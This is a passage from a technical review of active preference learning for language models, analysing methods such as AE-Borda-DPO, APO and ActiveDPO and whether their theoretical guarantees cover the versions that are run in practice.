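For language models, Mehta and colleagues propose AE-Borda-DPO. The opposing responses now come from the reference model, so they are at least sensible text. The method replaces the kernel prediction with DPO's implicit reward and uses dropout to estimate uncertainty.

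Here dropout switches off a random 5% of the units in one layer near the output. Running the same response through the model several times gives several slightly different log-probabilities for each token. Their mean is the best estimate, and their standard deviation is the basis for the error bar. (The printed formula for the standard deviation omits the subtraction of the mean, presumably by mistake.)

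One round works like this:

1. Draw 96 prompts at random.
2. Sample several responses to each from the current model, and several opponents from the reference model.
3. Compute an optimistic and a pessimistic Borda score for each of the current model's responses. The optimistic score puts the response's log-probability at the top of its error bar, four standard deviations above the mean. The pessimistic score puts it at the bottom and raises its opponents' log-probabilities to the top.
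4. Keep the 32 prompts where the highest optimistic and highest pessimistic scores differ most.
5. For each, pair the response that has the highest optimistic score with a randomly chosen opponent and get a label.
6. Take one DPO training step on the 32 labelled pairs.

Unlike predictive entropy, dropout doesn't necessarily favour the request to name a kitten. If every copy of the model gives each of the eight names a probability of 1/8, the copies agree, so the error bar is zero. Dropout uncertainty is also more closely related to the reward, because the reference model stays fixed, so any variation in a response's log-probability changes its implicit reward.

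The dropout estimate still doesn't measure what the labels have left undetermined. The kernel's error bar has to shrink as labels accumulate nearby, but the dropout rate stays at 5% however many labels the developer buys, and there is no proof that the copies converge on the judge's preferences. Like predictive entropy, the estimate can also grow with a response's length, because Mehta and colleagues add up the error bars of the individual tokens, at least in the formula they give for a related method, AE-DPO.

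They tested the dropout measure on 20,560 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The log-probabilities of wrong answers varied more between copies than those of correct answers, at least when the model was willing to answer. They conclude that the measure is "at least correlated with the model's knowledge about the input". This result concerns factual knowledge. They ran the test on the model before preference training, so the variation existed before anyone had collected any preference labels.

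### What remains of the theorem

Most of the proof fails for AE-Borda-DPO, as the table shows.

| | AE-Borda | AE-Borda-DPO | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bars | Kernel formula | Dropout | No proof that they contain the true scores |
| Search | All prompts and responses | 96 prompts, a few responses each | Error bar on the selected response no longer limits the shortfall elsewhere |
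| Refitting | After every label | After 32 labels | Error bars stay fixed within a batch, so selected prompts may duplicate each other |
| Final policy | Highest pessimistic score | The trained language model | Proof concerns a different policy |

Changing the opponents matters least. As long as they come from a fixed distribution, the best response still has the highest Borda score, and a constant like L₁ still exists if rewards are bounded.

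Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is lost for AE-DPO, which uses the implicit reward directly, without a Borda score. They argue that this matters little, because the guarantees available from kernel approximations of neural networks would be weak.

### Experiments

AE-Borda itself did well on artificial problems close to the theorem's setting. Mehta and colleagues tested it on ten random reward functions with one-dimensional prompts and responses, using a budget of 500 labels, starting with 25 random ones. AE-Borda had the lowest regret (lost reward) at both the median prompt and the worst one. It beat uniform sampling and a version that drew prompts at random but chose the first response optimistically, so choosing the prompt helped.

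They tested AE-Borda-DPO by training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets, using eight of the possible model-dataset combinations. Two datasets already existed (Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and the Stanford Human Preferences collection of Reddit posts), and they built two more from requests for haikus and *Jeopardy!* questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with those of their starting versions, with each pair presented in both orders.

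The only baseline was uniform sampling. Mehta and colleagues report that AE-Borda-DPO consistently outperformed it, especially late in training, but they call the results "somewhat noisy with high standard error" because they could not do many repeat runs. They also left out the version with random prompts and optimistic first responses, which they had included in the artificial test, so any gain could come from the choice of responses instead of the choice of prompts. This is plausible because Melikidze and colleagues later found that choosing pairs with a large quality gap can improve DPO without any selection of prompts.

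On *Jeopardy!*, the labels ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Neither method raised the win rate significantly. AE-Borda-DPO declined to answer somewhat more often when its answer would have been wrong, but both methods rarely declined.

A separate experiment with AE-DPO included a more informative baseline, which selected prompts by the variance of their responses' log-probabilities. AE-DPO instead selects prompts by whether the uncertainty affects the value of the best available response. It did better than both this baseline and uniform sampling late in training on the Anthropic and Stanford datasets, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and existing preference data. These results were noisy too, again because there were few repeat runs.

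## What does a proof require, and why does entropy selection not have one?

Active Preference Optimization (APO), the method Das and colleagues propose, has a bound on the suboptimality gap that doesn't need AE-Borda's assumption about the Borda score. The proof relies on APO always labeling a pair at least as uncertain as any pair the final policy could get wrong. Entropy selection doesn't guarantee this, because a prompt can have low entropy even when the labels give almost no information about the difference in reward between its responses.

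### How APO chooses a pair

Das and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model and a reward that is linear in frozen features, r\*(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ\*. The feature map φ could be a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. As in Zhao and Jun's method, a pair's reward difference is z·θ\*, where z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′).

After each label, APO computes a new maximum likelihood estimate of the weights, θ̂. It also updates a matrix that records which feature directions the labels have covered:

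$$H_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} \sigma'(z_s\cdot\hat\theta_t)\, z_s z_s^\top .$$

Each labelled pair adds to H in the direction of its own z. It adds more if the model predicts a close result. The small constant λ makes H invertible before there are any labels. The confidence width of a pair is then

$$b_t(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H_t^{-1} z},$$

up to a factor that is the same for every pair. In each round, APO does the following:

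1. Compute the width of every pair of responses to every prompt.
2. Send the widest pair in the whole pool to the judge.
3. Refit the weights and update H.

The final policy averages the estimates from all T rounds and gives each prompt the response with the highest reward under that average.

To see how the width behaves, suppose there are two features and two kinds of pair, G and B. G pairs have z = (1, 0), and B pairs have z = (−½, √3/2), which has the same length but points 120 degrees away. The table shows the widths if the judge labels only G pairs, with λ = 1 and a sigmoid slope of 0.2.

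| Labels on G pairs | Width of G | Width of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

The labels on G leave B almost as uncertain as before, because most of B lies in a direction in which G has no component. APO would never keep labeling G, since B becomes the most uncertain pair after one label on G.

### The bound

The theorem assumes that every feature vector has a length of at most 1 and that θ\* has a length of at most S. It also requires the entries of θ\* to add up to zero, so that the weights are identifiable. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

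$$R(T) \le C\,S^{3/2}\sqrt{d\log\tfrac{ST}{d}+\log\tfrac{T}{\delta}}\;\sqrt{\log\!\Big(1+\tfrac{T}{\lambda\kappa d}\Big)}\;\sqrt{\frac{\kappa d}{T}},$$

where C is an unspecified constant. The last factor, √(κd/T), makes the bound shrink as labels accumulate. The first square root contributes another √d, so the whole bound is of order d√(κ/T), apart from S and logarithms.

The non-linearity factor κ is again the reciprocal of the sigmoid's smallest slope, here taken over every pair in the pool and every weight vector the assumptions allow:

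$$\kappa = \max_{z,\,\theta}\frac{1}{\sigma'(z\cdot\theta)} .$$

For example, κ is 9.5 if reward differences go up to 2, and 57 if they go up to 4. APO doesn't require the value of κ in advance.

The number of features matters even more. Suppose κ is 57 and every factor except d√(κ/T) equals 1. No policy can then lose more than 4 at any prompt, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 4. That takes about 360 labels with 10 features and 3.6 million with 1,000.

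### How the proof works

The proof has five steps:

1. *The estimates are accurate where there are labels.* With probability at least 1 − δ, the error θ\* − θ̂ has a length of at most γ in every round, if H is used to measure length. This way of measuring counts errors heavily in directions with many labels and lightly elsewhere, so the estimate can still be far off in a direction with few labels.
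2. *A wrong choice requires an error in the estimate.* Take any prompt, and let z be the feature difference between its best response and the response the policy gives. The policy loses z·θ\*. But it chose its response because the averaged estimate rated that response at least as highly as the best one. The loss is therefore at most the average of z·(θ\* − θ̂) over all rounds.
3. *The width limits the effect of the error.* By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, z·(θ\* − θ̂) is at most γ times the width of z in that round.
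4. *The labelled pair was at least as wide.* APO could have labelled z in that round, but it labelled the widest pair in the pool, z_t. So the width of z_t is at least the width of z.
5. *The labelled pairs cannot all be wide.* Each label narrows its own direction, and there are only d independent directions. A standard result, the elliptic potential lemma, turns this into a limit on the average width of the labelled pairs, which is of order √(κd/T).

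Multiplying that average width by γ gives the bound. The mistake z was at an arbitrary prompt, so the bound covers every prompt, like AE-Borda's bound.

Only the fourth step uses the selection rule. Written out, it is

$$b_t(z) \le b_t(z_t)\quad\text{for every pair } z \text{ at every prompt.}$$

The other steps also work for random selection and entropy selection if they use the same estimates and averaging. But without the fourth step, the proof only shows that the confidence intervals narrow for pairs the judge has labelled, and the policy's mistakes may be on other pairs.

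Entropy selection takes z_t from the prompt where the model's responses are most spread out. That spread depends on the model's output probabilities, and its formula doesn't include H, so the chosen pair need not be wide.

The proof also works with a weaker inequality. If a method always labelled a pair whose width was at least a fraction c of the widest pair's, the bound would be 1/c times larger. Entropy selection would have this guarantee if high-entropy prompts always supplied such pairs, but in the table above, c is below 0.04 after 5,000 labels on G.

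The same inequality appears in Das and colleagues' more general algorithm, APO-Gen, which assumes neither a linear reward nor the Bradley-Terry model. APO-Gen keeps a set of functions that predict the probability that one response beats another, and discards those that fit the labels too poorly. The width of a pair is the largest difference between the predictions that any two remaining functions make for it. APO-Gen labels the widest pair among the responses it hasn't ruled out. Its bound is on the loss in win probability instead of reward. The bound still falls like 1/√T, but under the Bradley-Terry model it grows with κ instead of √κ.

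### A limit for every selection method

Das and colleagues' 2025 conference version adds another theorem showing that no way of choosing labels can beat the order d/√T on every problem. In their construction, each response is a list of d entries, each either +½ or −½. Each entry has a weight of +1/√T or −1/√T, and the learner has to find out which. The weights are so small that judges' choices are close to coin flips, and T labels aren't enough to identify all the signs. For any method, there is some combination of signs where it gets at least 15% of them wrong on average, and each wrong sign adds about 1/√T to the loss.

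APO's bound therefore has the best possible dependence on d and T, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't settle the dependence on κ. When T is much larger than d², the reward differences in the construction are tiny, so κ is close to its minimum of 4. Das and colleagues conjecture that the factor √κ is unavoidable, because the gap is measured in rewards, while labels only give information about win probabilities.

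This limit applies to APO and random selection alike, so it can't show that one is better than the other.

### Where random selection fails

Das and colleagues also prove that, with random selection, the gap can stay constant when the budget is much smaller than the number of prompts. The earlier version of their paper works this out for a case with two features.

Each of N prompts has two responses, a and a′, and a is always better. The pair is of kind B at one prompt and of kind G at the others. The true weights are θ\* = α(½, √3/2), which point halfway between G and B, so the reward difference is α/2 at every prompt.

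Suppose the random draws miss the B prompt and the judge prefers a every time. The maximum likelihood estimate, restricted to a length of at most α, is then (α, 0). It puts all the weight on the first feature because only that weight makes the observed labels more likely. It ranks every G pair correctly, but at the B prompt it predicts a reward difference of −α/2, so the policy gives the worse response there and loses α/2.

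Das and colleagues choose α = 2 ln(N − 1), which makes the judge almost certain to prefer a. The probability of failure is then

$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^{2T} \ge 1-\frac{2T}{N}.$$

With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, random selection fails with a probability of at least 0.90 and loses 9.2 at the B prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the loss is only about 0.0009, which is too small to show up in any win rate. The failure is also temporary, because random selection has a 50% chance of finding the B prompt within about 6,900 labels, and one label there would almost certainly correct the estimate.

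It's tempting to put this result next to APO's upper bound and conclude that APO must do better on the same problem, but the two theorems don't show that. The allowed weights are so long that κ is about 10⁸. At 500 labels, √(κd/T) alone is about 630, while no policy can lose more than 9.2. The weights also add up to about 25, so the problem violates the condition that they sum to zero. (Adding a third feature and tilting the plane that contains θ\*, G and B would fix this, but κ would be just as large.)

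APO does better here. All pairs start with the same width. If the first label goes to a G prompt, all G pairs become slightly narrower, leaving the B pair the widest, so APO labels the B prompt in one of its first two rounds. When the judge has preferred a in both kinds of pair, which has probability 99.98% with one label on each, the maximum likelihood estimate is exactly θ\*.

The failure doesn't depend on the enormous rewards either. They help avoid contradictory labels, which would leave the estimate's second weight undetermined because only the estimate's length is restricted. A regularised estimate, which adds a penalty for large weights, sets the second weight to zero unless the labels provide evidence for another value. With this estimate, random selection also fails when α is only 2. The reward difference is then 1, κ is 9.5, and 500 random labels include none for the B prompt 95%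 of the time.

APO's bound is still very loose in this milder case. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 80,000 labels for the bound to fall below the largest possible loss, although a few dozen labels split between G and B would usually be enough to rank both correctly.

### The same problem with entropy selection

The milder example can be adapted to entropy selection. The adaptation is not from Das and colleagues.

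Suppose each G prompt has eight possible versions of a and eight of a′, with identical features within each group, while the B prompt has only one version of each. The model gives equal probability to versions with the same features, so its entropy at a G prompt never falls below ln 8, or 2.08 nats, even after it has learned to write only versions of a. Its entropy at the B prompt cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Every G prompt therefore ranks above the B prompt, however training changes the model.

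Entropy selection labels only G prompts until it has used all 9,999. If it may label a prompt more than once, it never reaches the B prompt. Comparing two versions of a gives no information, and comparing a with a′ reveals only the first weight. A regularised estimate is then (c, 0), where c approaches the correct value of 1 as labels accumulate. At the B prompt, the estimated reward difference is −c/2, or about −0.5, but the true difference is +1. The gap stays at 1 as long as only G prompts are labelled.

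Random selection would also usually miss a single B prompt, but entropy selection fails even when B prompts are common. Suppose the pool contains 5,000 prompts of each kind. Random selection uses about half its labels on B prompts and soon learns both weights. Entropy selection uses its first 5,000 labels on G prompts and until then gets every B prompt wrong, so its average loss is 0.5. Drawing a random batch of prompts before ranking them, as Muldrew and colleagues do, doesn't help if the batch is several times larger than the number of labels, because the batch will contain enough G prompts to use up all the labels.

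The margin rule can fail in a similar way. Under the estimate (c, 0), the predicted reward difference is c for a G pair and half that for a B pair, so this rule also ranks G pairs higher. It avoids this failure in the evenly mixed pool because its first batch is effectively random and almost certainly includes B prompts. If only one of 10,000 prompts were B, a first batch of 128 would miss it about 99% of the time.

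With a third feature added, the example meets all the conditions of APO's theorem. Those conditions alone therefore cannot guarantee that entropy selection does better as its budget grows. A proof would need another assumption that ties entropy to reward uncertainty, such as the fraction c above.

Entropy selection may still work on real data. The example assigns entropies so that only the low-entropy prompts contain a certain feature direction, and a real dataset may not look like this. If its high-entropy prompts cover all the feature directions, entropy selection can learn the whole reward, though perhaps no faster than random selection.

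### Uncertainty sampling in ordinary classification

Researchers have studied uncertainty sampling for much longer in ordinary classification, where it means labelling the items whose class the model is least sure of. Even there, it has no general guarantee. Uncertainty in classification is about the label itself, so these results apply more directly to rules that choose close pairs than to predictive entropy.

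A basic obstacle is sampling bias, which Dasgupta (2009), in *The Two Faces of Active Learning*, illustrates with items on a line. The learner has to find a threshold and call everything to its right positive. The items form four groups, from left to right:

| Group | Share of items | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
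| 4 | 45% | Positive |

The first few random labels will probably come from the two large groups, so the initial threshold lands near the middle, in group 3. The learner then keeps querying items near the threshold, which refines its position within group 3. It never queries group 2, which it confidently classifies as negative. Its error settles at 5%, while a threshold between groups 1 and 2 would have an error of only 2.5%. Dasgupta points out that even infinitely many labels would not correct this.

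The labels that uncertainty sampling starts with can determine its outcome. Mussmann and Liang (2018) explain why in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*. Training on randomly selected examples minimises a smooth convex loss that stands in for the error rate. They show that uncertainty sampling approximately follows the slope of the error rate itself, which can have several local minima. They prove that, under conditions that include strong regularisation, it converges to a point where a smoothed version of this slope is zero, but that point may be a poor local minimum. In their artificial example, different starting labels led to error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, compared with about 20% for random selection.

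Having many features can also make uncertainty sampling worse than random selection. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, prove this for logistic regression, the model that APO fits to feature differences. Their result holds even if the labels have no noise and the learner uses the best possible boundary to decide which items are uncertain, so a better estimate of the uncertainty wouldn't solve the problem. The effect is stronger when the classes are close together, and their experiments on 20 datasets support this. The same problem could arise in preference learning on a language model's features, which can easily outnumber the labels.

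Uncertainty sampling also beats random selection on some constructed problems. *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (2024) describes one for neural networks. Its main comparison shows that sampling by uncertainty or by diversity makes the test error negligible, while random selection with the same number of labels leaves the error above a constant. As in Das and colleagues' example, random selection tends to miss the items that matter.

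### Conditions under which uncertainty sampling converges

Some versions of uncertainty sampling do have guarantees. Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, analyse a rule that looks at items one at a time and asks for the label of item x with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\mu\,|\theta\cdot x|},$$

where θ is the current classifier and μ > 0 is a setting. An item on the boundary always gets a label, but with μ = 1 an item with a score of 9 still gets one a tenth of the time. The learner can therefore discover that it was confidently wrong, which it can't do if it only ever labels the most uncertain items.

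Raj and Bach prove that the error falls like 1/n if some linear rule classifies every item correctly with a margin, where n counts all the items the learner has seen, labeled or not. With noisy labels, their bound has an extra term that grows with the noise and doesn't shrink as n increases. Preference labels are noisy under the Bradley-Terry model. When two responses differ in reward by 1, the judge prefers the worse one 27% of the time.

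Liu and Li (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, give a broader condition. If a learner asks for a label with probability U, its average update is the usual gradient multiplied by U, so it is training on a different loss, which they call the equivalent loss. They prove an upper bound on the excess error when this loss is convex. With a suitable learning rate, the main term of the bound is no larger than the one for random selection at the same expected number of labels, though this compares upper bounds rather than the errors themselves.

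The equivalent loss isn't always convex. Suppose U is the probability the model gives to the less likely label, and the model is trained with the log-loss. An item's average weight is U times its gradient weight. For an item on the boundary, both are 0.5, so the average weight is 0.25. For an item the model gets wrong at a margin of 4, the gradient weight is 0.98 but U is only 0.018, so the average weight is about 0.018. The model corrects its worst mistakes least because it rarely trains on them. Muldrew and colleagues' margin rule is meant to select these same mistakes.

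A guarantee also exists for choosing items by their loss, which is closer to the purpose of the margin rule. *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms* (2023) proves convergence rates for it when the training loss is smooth and convex. The proof assumes the learner has an unbiased, noiseless estimate of each item's loss before seeing its label. The margin doesn't provide one, because it is equally large for a confident mistake and a confident correct ranking.

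### Avoiding the bias

The most direct way to avoid sampling bias is to consider every rule that still fits the labels, not only the best one. In Dasgupta's example, the first labels leave every threshold between groups 1 and 4 possible. Those thresholds classify group 2 differently, so a learner that tracks all of them will request labels from that group. APO's confidence width serves the same purpose for rewards, because it is large wherever the weight vectors that still fit the labels assign different rewards.

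Another option is to select at random with unequal probabilities and correct for them in training. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford weight each label by the inverse of its selection probability, so the label of an item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times. Their learner converges to the best classifier available, and they prove bounds on the number of labels it needs. This correction wouldn't work for a rule that always takes the highest-entropy prompts, because the prompts it never selects have no labels to reweight.

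A learner can also reserve part of the budget for random selection. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018) considers a method that starts with random labels and then draws a fixed share of the remaining ones at random. It proves that, under its assumptions about the data, this method converges to the same classifier as random selection. In the pool with 5,000 G prompts and 5,000 B prompts, if a tenth of the labels were chosen at random, about one label in 20 would go to a B prompt, so a learner using entropy selection for the rest would eventually learn both weights. With only one B prompt in 10,000, finding it through that random share would take far longer than selecting at random with the full budget.

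Even a method that avoids the bias may save few labels if judges are noisy. Without noise, repeated halving finds a threshold among a million items with about 20 labels, while random selection needs on the order of a million for the same accuracy. With noise, if the best available rule disagrees with a share ν of the labels, the lower bounds Dasgupta reviews grow like dν²/ε² for active learning and dν/ε² for random selection, a ratio of ν. Here d measures the complexity of the rules and ε is the allowed excess error. If every pair had a reward difference of 1, ν would be 0.27, so on the hardest problems the best selection method might still need about a quarter as many labels as random selection, ignoring constants.

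## Do the proofs cover the algorithms that are run on language models?

The proofs for APO and ActiveDPO do not cover the full procedure that researchers run on language models. In practice, both methods use a score that resembles the one in the theory but change most of the rest of the procedure. Some of these changes are harmless and one is easy to fix, but others mean the theorem applies to a different policy.

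### APO in practice

APO's theorem assumes a learner that labels one pair at a time, refits its weights exactly, and gives each prompt the response with the highest estimated reward. The version that Das and colleagues run on language models works like this:

1. Take a fixed pool of prompts with existing pairs of responses, and compute each pair's feature difference z.
2. Compute every pair's width from the matrix V = λI + Σ zz^⊤, where the sum runs over the labelled pairs.
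3. Send the B widest pairs to the judge together.
4. Take gradient steps on the log-loss, add the B pairs to V, and go back to step 2 until the budget is gone.
5. Train the language model on the final reward model, using PPO with the usual penalty.

The matrix V takes less computation to update than H because it leaves out the sigmoid slopes. Das and colleagues correctly say that using V instead of H does not affect the theoretical result. A pair's width under H is at most √κ times its width under V. The proof already uses this inequality for the labelled pair, and the inequality applies equally to the pair that the policy gets wrong, so the order of the bound stays the same.

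As a side effect of the change, the judge's answers don't influence which pairs are chosen next when the encoder is frozen, because V depends only on the features. A developer could choose all T pairs before collecting any labels. V also counts a label on a pair with a reward difference of 4 and a label on a tie equally, although the label on the tie carries about 14 times as much information about the weights.

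Das and colleagues do not claim that their proof covers the batches, the gradient steps or PPO. The proof requires each labelled pair to be at least as wide as any pair the policy could get wrong, but only the widest pair in a batch is certain to meet this condition. If 100 prompts share almost the same feature difference and it is the widest, all 100 may go to the judge together, even if one label would have left another direction more uncertain than theirs. Counting only the widest pair in each batch still gives a bound, but it is √B times larger, where B is the batch size. In one experiment, Das and colleagues used 2,000 labels in 20 batches of 100, which would make the bound ten times larger.

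A cheap repair exists, though it is not in their paper. Because V doesn't depend on the labels, APO could add each chosen pair to V before choosing the next, without waiting for the judge. It would then select the same pairs as it would one at a time. The original bound would hold again, up to constants and logarithms, for a greedy policy that uses the exact estimate from all T labels. (The theorem averages the estimates from every round, while the practical version uses only the last one. With V this is harmless, because a pair's width never grows as labels accumulate, so its final width is no larger than its average width.)

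The gradient steps are a smaller problem if the developer trains only a linear layer. The log-loss is then convex, so enough well-chosen steps will bring the weights arbitrarily close to the exact estimate. But Das and colleagues don't work out how close the weights need to be.

The theorem's policy always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, while PPO with a penalty aims for a policy proportional to π_ref·e^(r/β). Suppose one of two responses has a reward higher by 1, the reference model gives it a probability of 0.001, and β is 0.2. Even with a perfect reward model and perfect training, PPO would raise that probability only to about 0.13, so the policy's average reward would be about 0.87 below the best possible. More labels cannot reduce this loss. Developers accept it because the penalty protects them against errors in the reward model, but the suboptimality gap includes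 all of it.

The pool is also narrower in the experiments than in the theory. The theorem compares the policy's response with the best one on a fixed list, and APO must be able to send any pair from that list to the judge. In the experiments, APO can send only existing pairs, and the model then writes new responses. A new response may differ from the old ones in a feature direction that no pair in the pool covers, and APO's labels would then be little help in estimating its reward.

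### Features that move during training

Another gap is the assumption that the reward is linear. In the 2025 version of the paper, Das and colleagues argue that this assumption is not restrictive if the developer trains only a new last layer on top of a fixed encoder, but they acknowledge that in practice the encoder needs training too.

This undermines the linear argument, in which each label permanently reduces the uncertainty along a fixed direction. Take the G and B pairs from the earlier example, and suppose the encoder initially gives both the same features, z = (1, 0). After 500 labels on G, both have a width of 0.10, and APO treats B as well understood. Then training changes the encoder, and B moves to (−½, √3/2). If the developer recalculates the widths with the new features, B's width is 0.87. If the developer keeps the old matrix instead, it describes the coverage of directions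 whose meaning has changed.

The elliptic potential lemma fails here because an encoder that changes during training can keep turning covered directions into uncovered ones. The true weights θ\* also lose their meaning, since weights that fit the old features may not fit the new ones. In addition, the encoder may need labels on B to learn that B differs from G, but APO's selection rule does not favor those labels while B's width is 0.10.

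Das and colleagues point to APO-Gen as the answer. Its bound has the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_E\,\log(NT)}{T}},$$

where N is roughly the number of functions in the class, ignoring small differences between them. The eluder dimension, d_E, is the length of the longest series of questions in which each answer can still come as a surprise after the earlier ones. Both numbers are manageable for a small class of functions. But if a network is large enough to fit any pattern of answers to T questions, each new answer can be a surprise and d_E is at least T. The bound is then above 1, while the largest possible loss in win probability is 0.5. APO-Gen also requires the largest disagreement between any two functions that fit the labels, which is impractical to compute exactly for a language model. The language-model experiments use the linear version instead.

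### ActiveDPO's gradient score

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, ICLR 2026) takes another approach to non-linear rewards, replacing the frozen features with gradients. The gradient of a response's implicit reward lists how much the reward would change if each weight in the model changed slightly. The reward is nearly linear in small changes to the weights, so the gradient can serve as a feature vector.

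Write r̂ for the implicit reward and g for the difference between the gradients of two responses. The score is

$$s(x,a,a')=\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g},\qquad g=\nabla \hat r(x,a)-\nabla \hat r(x,a'),$$

where V now adds up gg^⊤ over the labelled pairs. This is APO's width with gradients in place of features. It is high when a label would change the weights in a direction that earlier labels haven't covered.

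The vector g is β times the bracketed difference in the DPO gradient, a difference the margin rule leaves out. The gradient score leaves out the weight w instead, so it doesn't directly depend on how confidently the model ranks the pair.

In each round of the experiments, the current model generates three responses to each of 1,000 random prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. ActiveDPO selects 50 of these, adding each one to V before choosing the next, a correction that APO doesn't make within its batches. It then trains the model with DPO, and the next round starts with new responses and gradients.

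### What Proposition 1 says

The theoretical support for the score is Proposition 1, a bound on the error of an estimated reward difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every prompt, every pair of responses and every round,

$$\Big|\big[\hat r(x,a)-\hat r(x,a')\big]-\big[r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,a')\big]\Big|\;\le\;\nu_T\, s(x,a,a')+\varepsilon .$$

Here s is the score up to a scaling factor, ν_T is a multiplier that is the same for all pairs, and ε is an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. The estimated reward difference must be nearly right when the score is low but could be badly wrong when it is high, so *ActiveDPO* sends pairs with high scores to the judge.

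The proposition applies to a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The network must be very wide, and its training loss must penalize moving away from the initial weights. Lin and colleagues also assume Bradley-Terry labels, a true reward between −1 and 1, and some technical conditions on the inputs. The result extends earlier work by Verma and colleagues on neural dueling bandits.

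Making a network very wide solves the problem of features that change during training. Each weight then needs to change only slightly for the output to change a lot, so the gradients of the output with respect to the weights stay almost constant and act almost like fixed features. The neural tangent kernel is based on this idea and uses these gradients to measure how similar two inputs are.

The width this requires is enormous, however. For a network with m units per layer and L layers, the movement of the gradients after t rounds contributes an error of

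$$C\,\lambda^{-5/6}\,t^{4/3}\,m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}\;L^{9/2}.$$

For a two-layer network and ten rounds, with C and λ equal to 1, the width has to be about 10²¹ to bring this term down to 1. Even an error of 1 is large, because true reward differences cannot exceed 2. The layers of a language model are a few thousand units wide, so the proposition gives no useful bound for a network of realistic size. The calculation doesn't show that the gradients in a real model move much, because bounds like this are often very loose.

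### How the experiments depart from Proposition 1

The experiments in *ActiveDPO* use Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. They depart from the proposition in several ways:

- These models are transformers, not fully connected networks. The proof needs two facts about wide networks: the gradients stay nearly constant, and the trained network behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with exact error bars. Lin and colleagues cite a proof of the first for transformers. They say that no general proof of the second exists, and call this the "principal theoretical gap". The main text is more confident and says that the conclusions extend to transformers.
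- Training uses the standard DPO loss without the penalty on the weights. Lin and colleagues adjust β instead. In their pseudocode, each round also trains the previous model on the newest batch, whereas the proposition's loss includes all the labelled pairs.
- The gradients come from LoRA, a technique that fine-tunes a small set of added weights in place of the whole model. These gradients are only 1–2% as long as the full ones, so the score ignores uncertainty that only the other weights would reveal.
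- A random projection compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Lin and colleagues justify this with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that such projections roughly preserve inner products. But the score also contains the inverse of V, which can magnify small errors, and they don't bound the effect.
- Before computing the score, ActiveDPO scales every gradient to a length of 1. If two gradients point the same way and have lengths of 1 and 3, they differ by 2 before scaling and by nothing afterwards.

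The scaling departs most clearly from the theory, because the proposition's error bar depends on the sizes of the gradients. Lin and colleagues introduced the scaling to remove a bias related to response length, but they contradict themselves about the direction of that bias. They say when describing the method that longer texts have smaller gradients, so the raw score would favour short ones, but when discussing the results they say that longer responses have larger gradients and the raw score would favour those. The second account is more plausible because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, though the gradients of different tokens can partly cancel.

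ActiveDPO projects gradients onto 8,192 directions, so at 50 labels per round, the labelled pairs need at least 164 rounds to cover them all. Until then, a pair's score depends mostly on how much of its gradient lies outside the directions already covered, unless V includes a large regularising term. In practice, ActiveDPO therefore selects for variety more than for precisely calibrated uncertainty.

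### From an estimation error to a policy

Even where Proposition 1 applies, it bounds the error in a reward difference, not the reward lost by the final policy. The two are closely related in DPO because the implicit reward determines the trained policy. If every estimated reward difference were within e of the truth, the policy would give each response a probability within a factor of exp(e/β) of the ideal penalised policy's. With β = 0.1 and e = 0.2, the two probabilities could differ by a factor of up to 7.4.

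A guarantee for the policy would therefore need the errors to become small for all pairs as labels accumulate. Proposition 1 relates each pair's error to its score, but it doesn't show that ActiveDPO's choices bring the scores down. APO's proof does show this for its confidence widths. The 2026 text of *ActiveDPO* has no such argument, even in the appendix, where the formal version of the proposition bounds the same estimation error. Lin and colleagues cite another paper by Verma and colleagues, *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025), as having a theoretical guarantee with a neural reward, but note that its method doesn't use the language model itself to collect data.

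### Ji, Kveton and Shen

Three other methods start from similar mathematics but bound different quantities.

Ji, He and Gu propose APPO in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. Prompts arrive one at a time, in any order. The learner chooses which responses to compare and asks the judge for a label only when the uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold. Assuming that reward is linear in d known features, they prove that the total reward lost over all rounds is of order d²/Δ and that the number of labels is of order d²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Δ is the gap in reward that separates the best response from the others, over all prompts. With 10 features, d²/Δ² is 400 if Δ is 0.5, and 40,000 if Δ is 0.05. The bound on total loss guarantees nothing about prompts that never arrived, whereas APO's bound covers every prompt in the pool.

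Their practical version, ADPO, sends a pair to the judge only if its implicit reward margin is small, which is the reverse of Muldrew and colleagues' rule. For the other pairs, it trains the model using the model's own ranking as the label. This removes the safeguard in the theory, because the margin can be large when the ranking is wrong, and ADPO would then train on the mistake.

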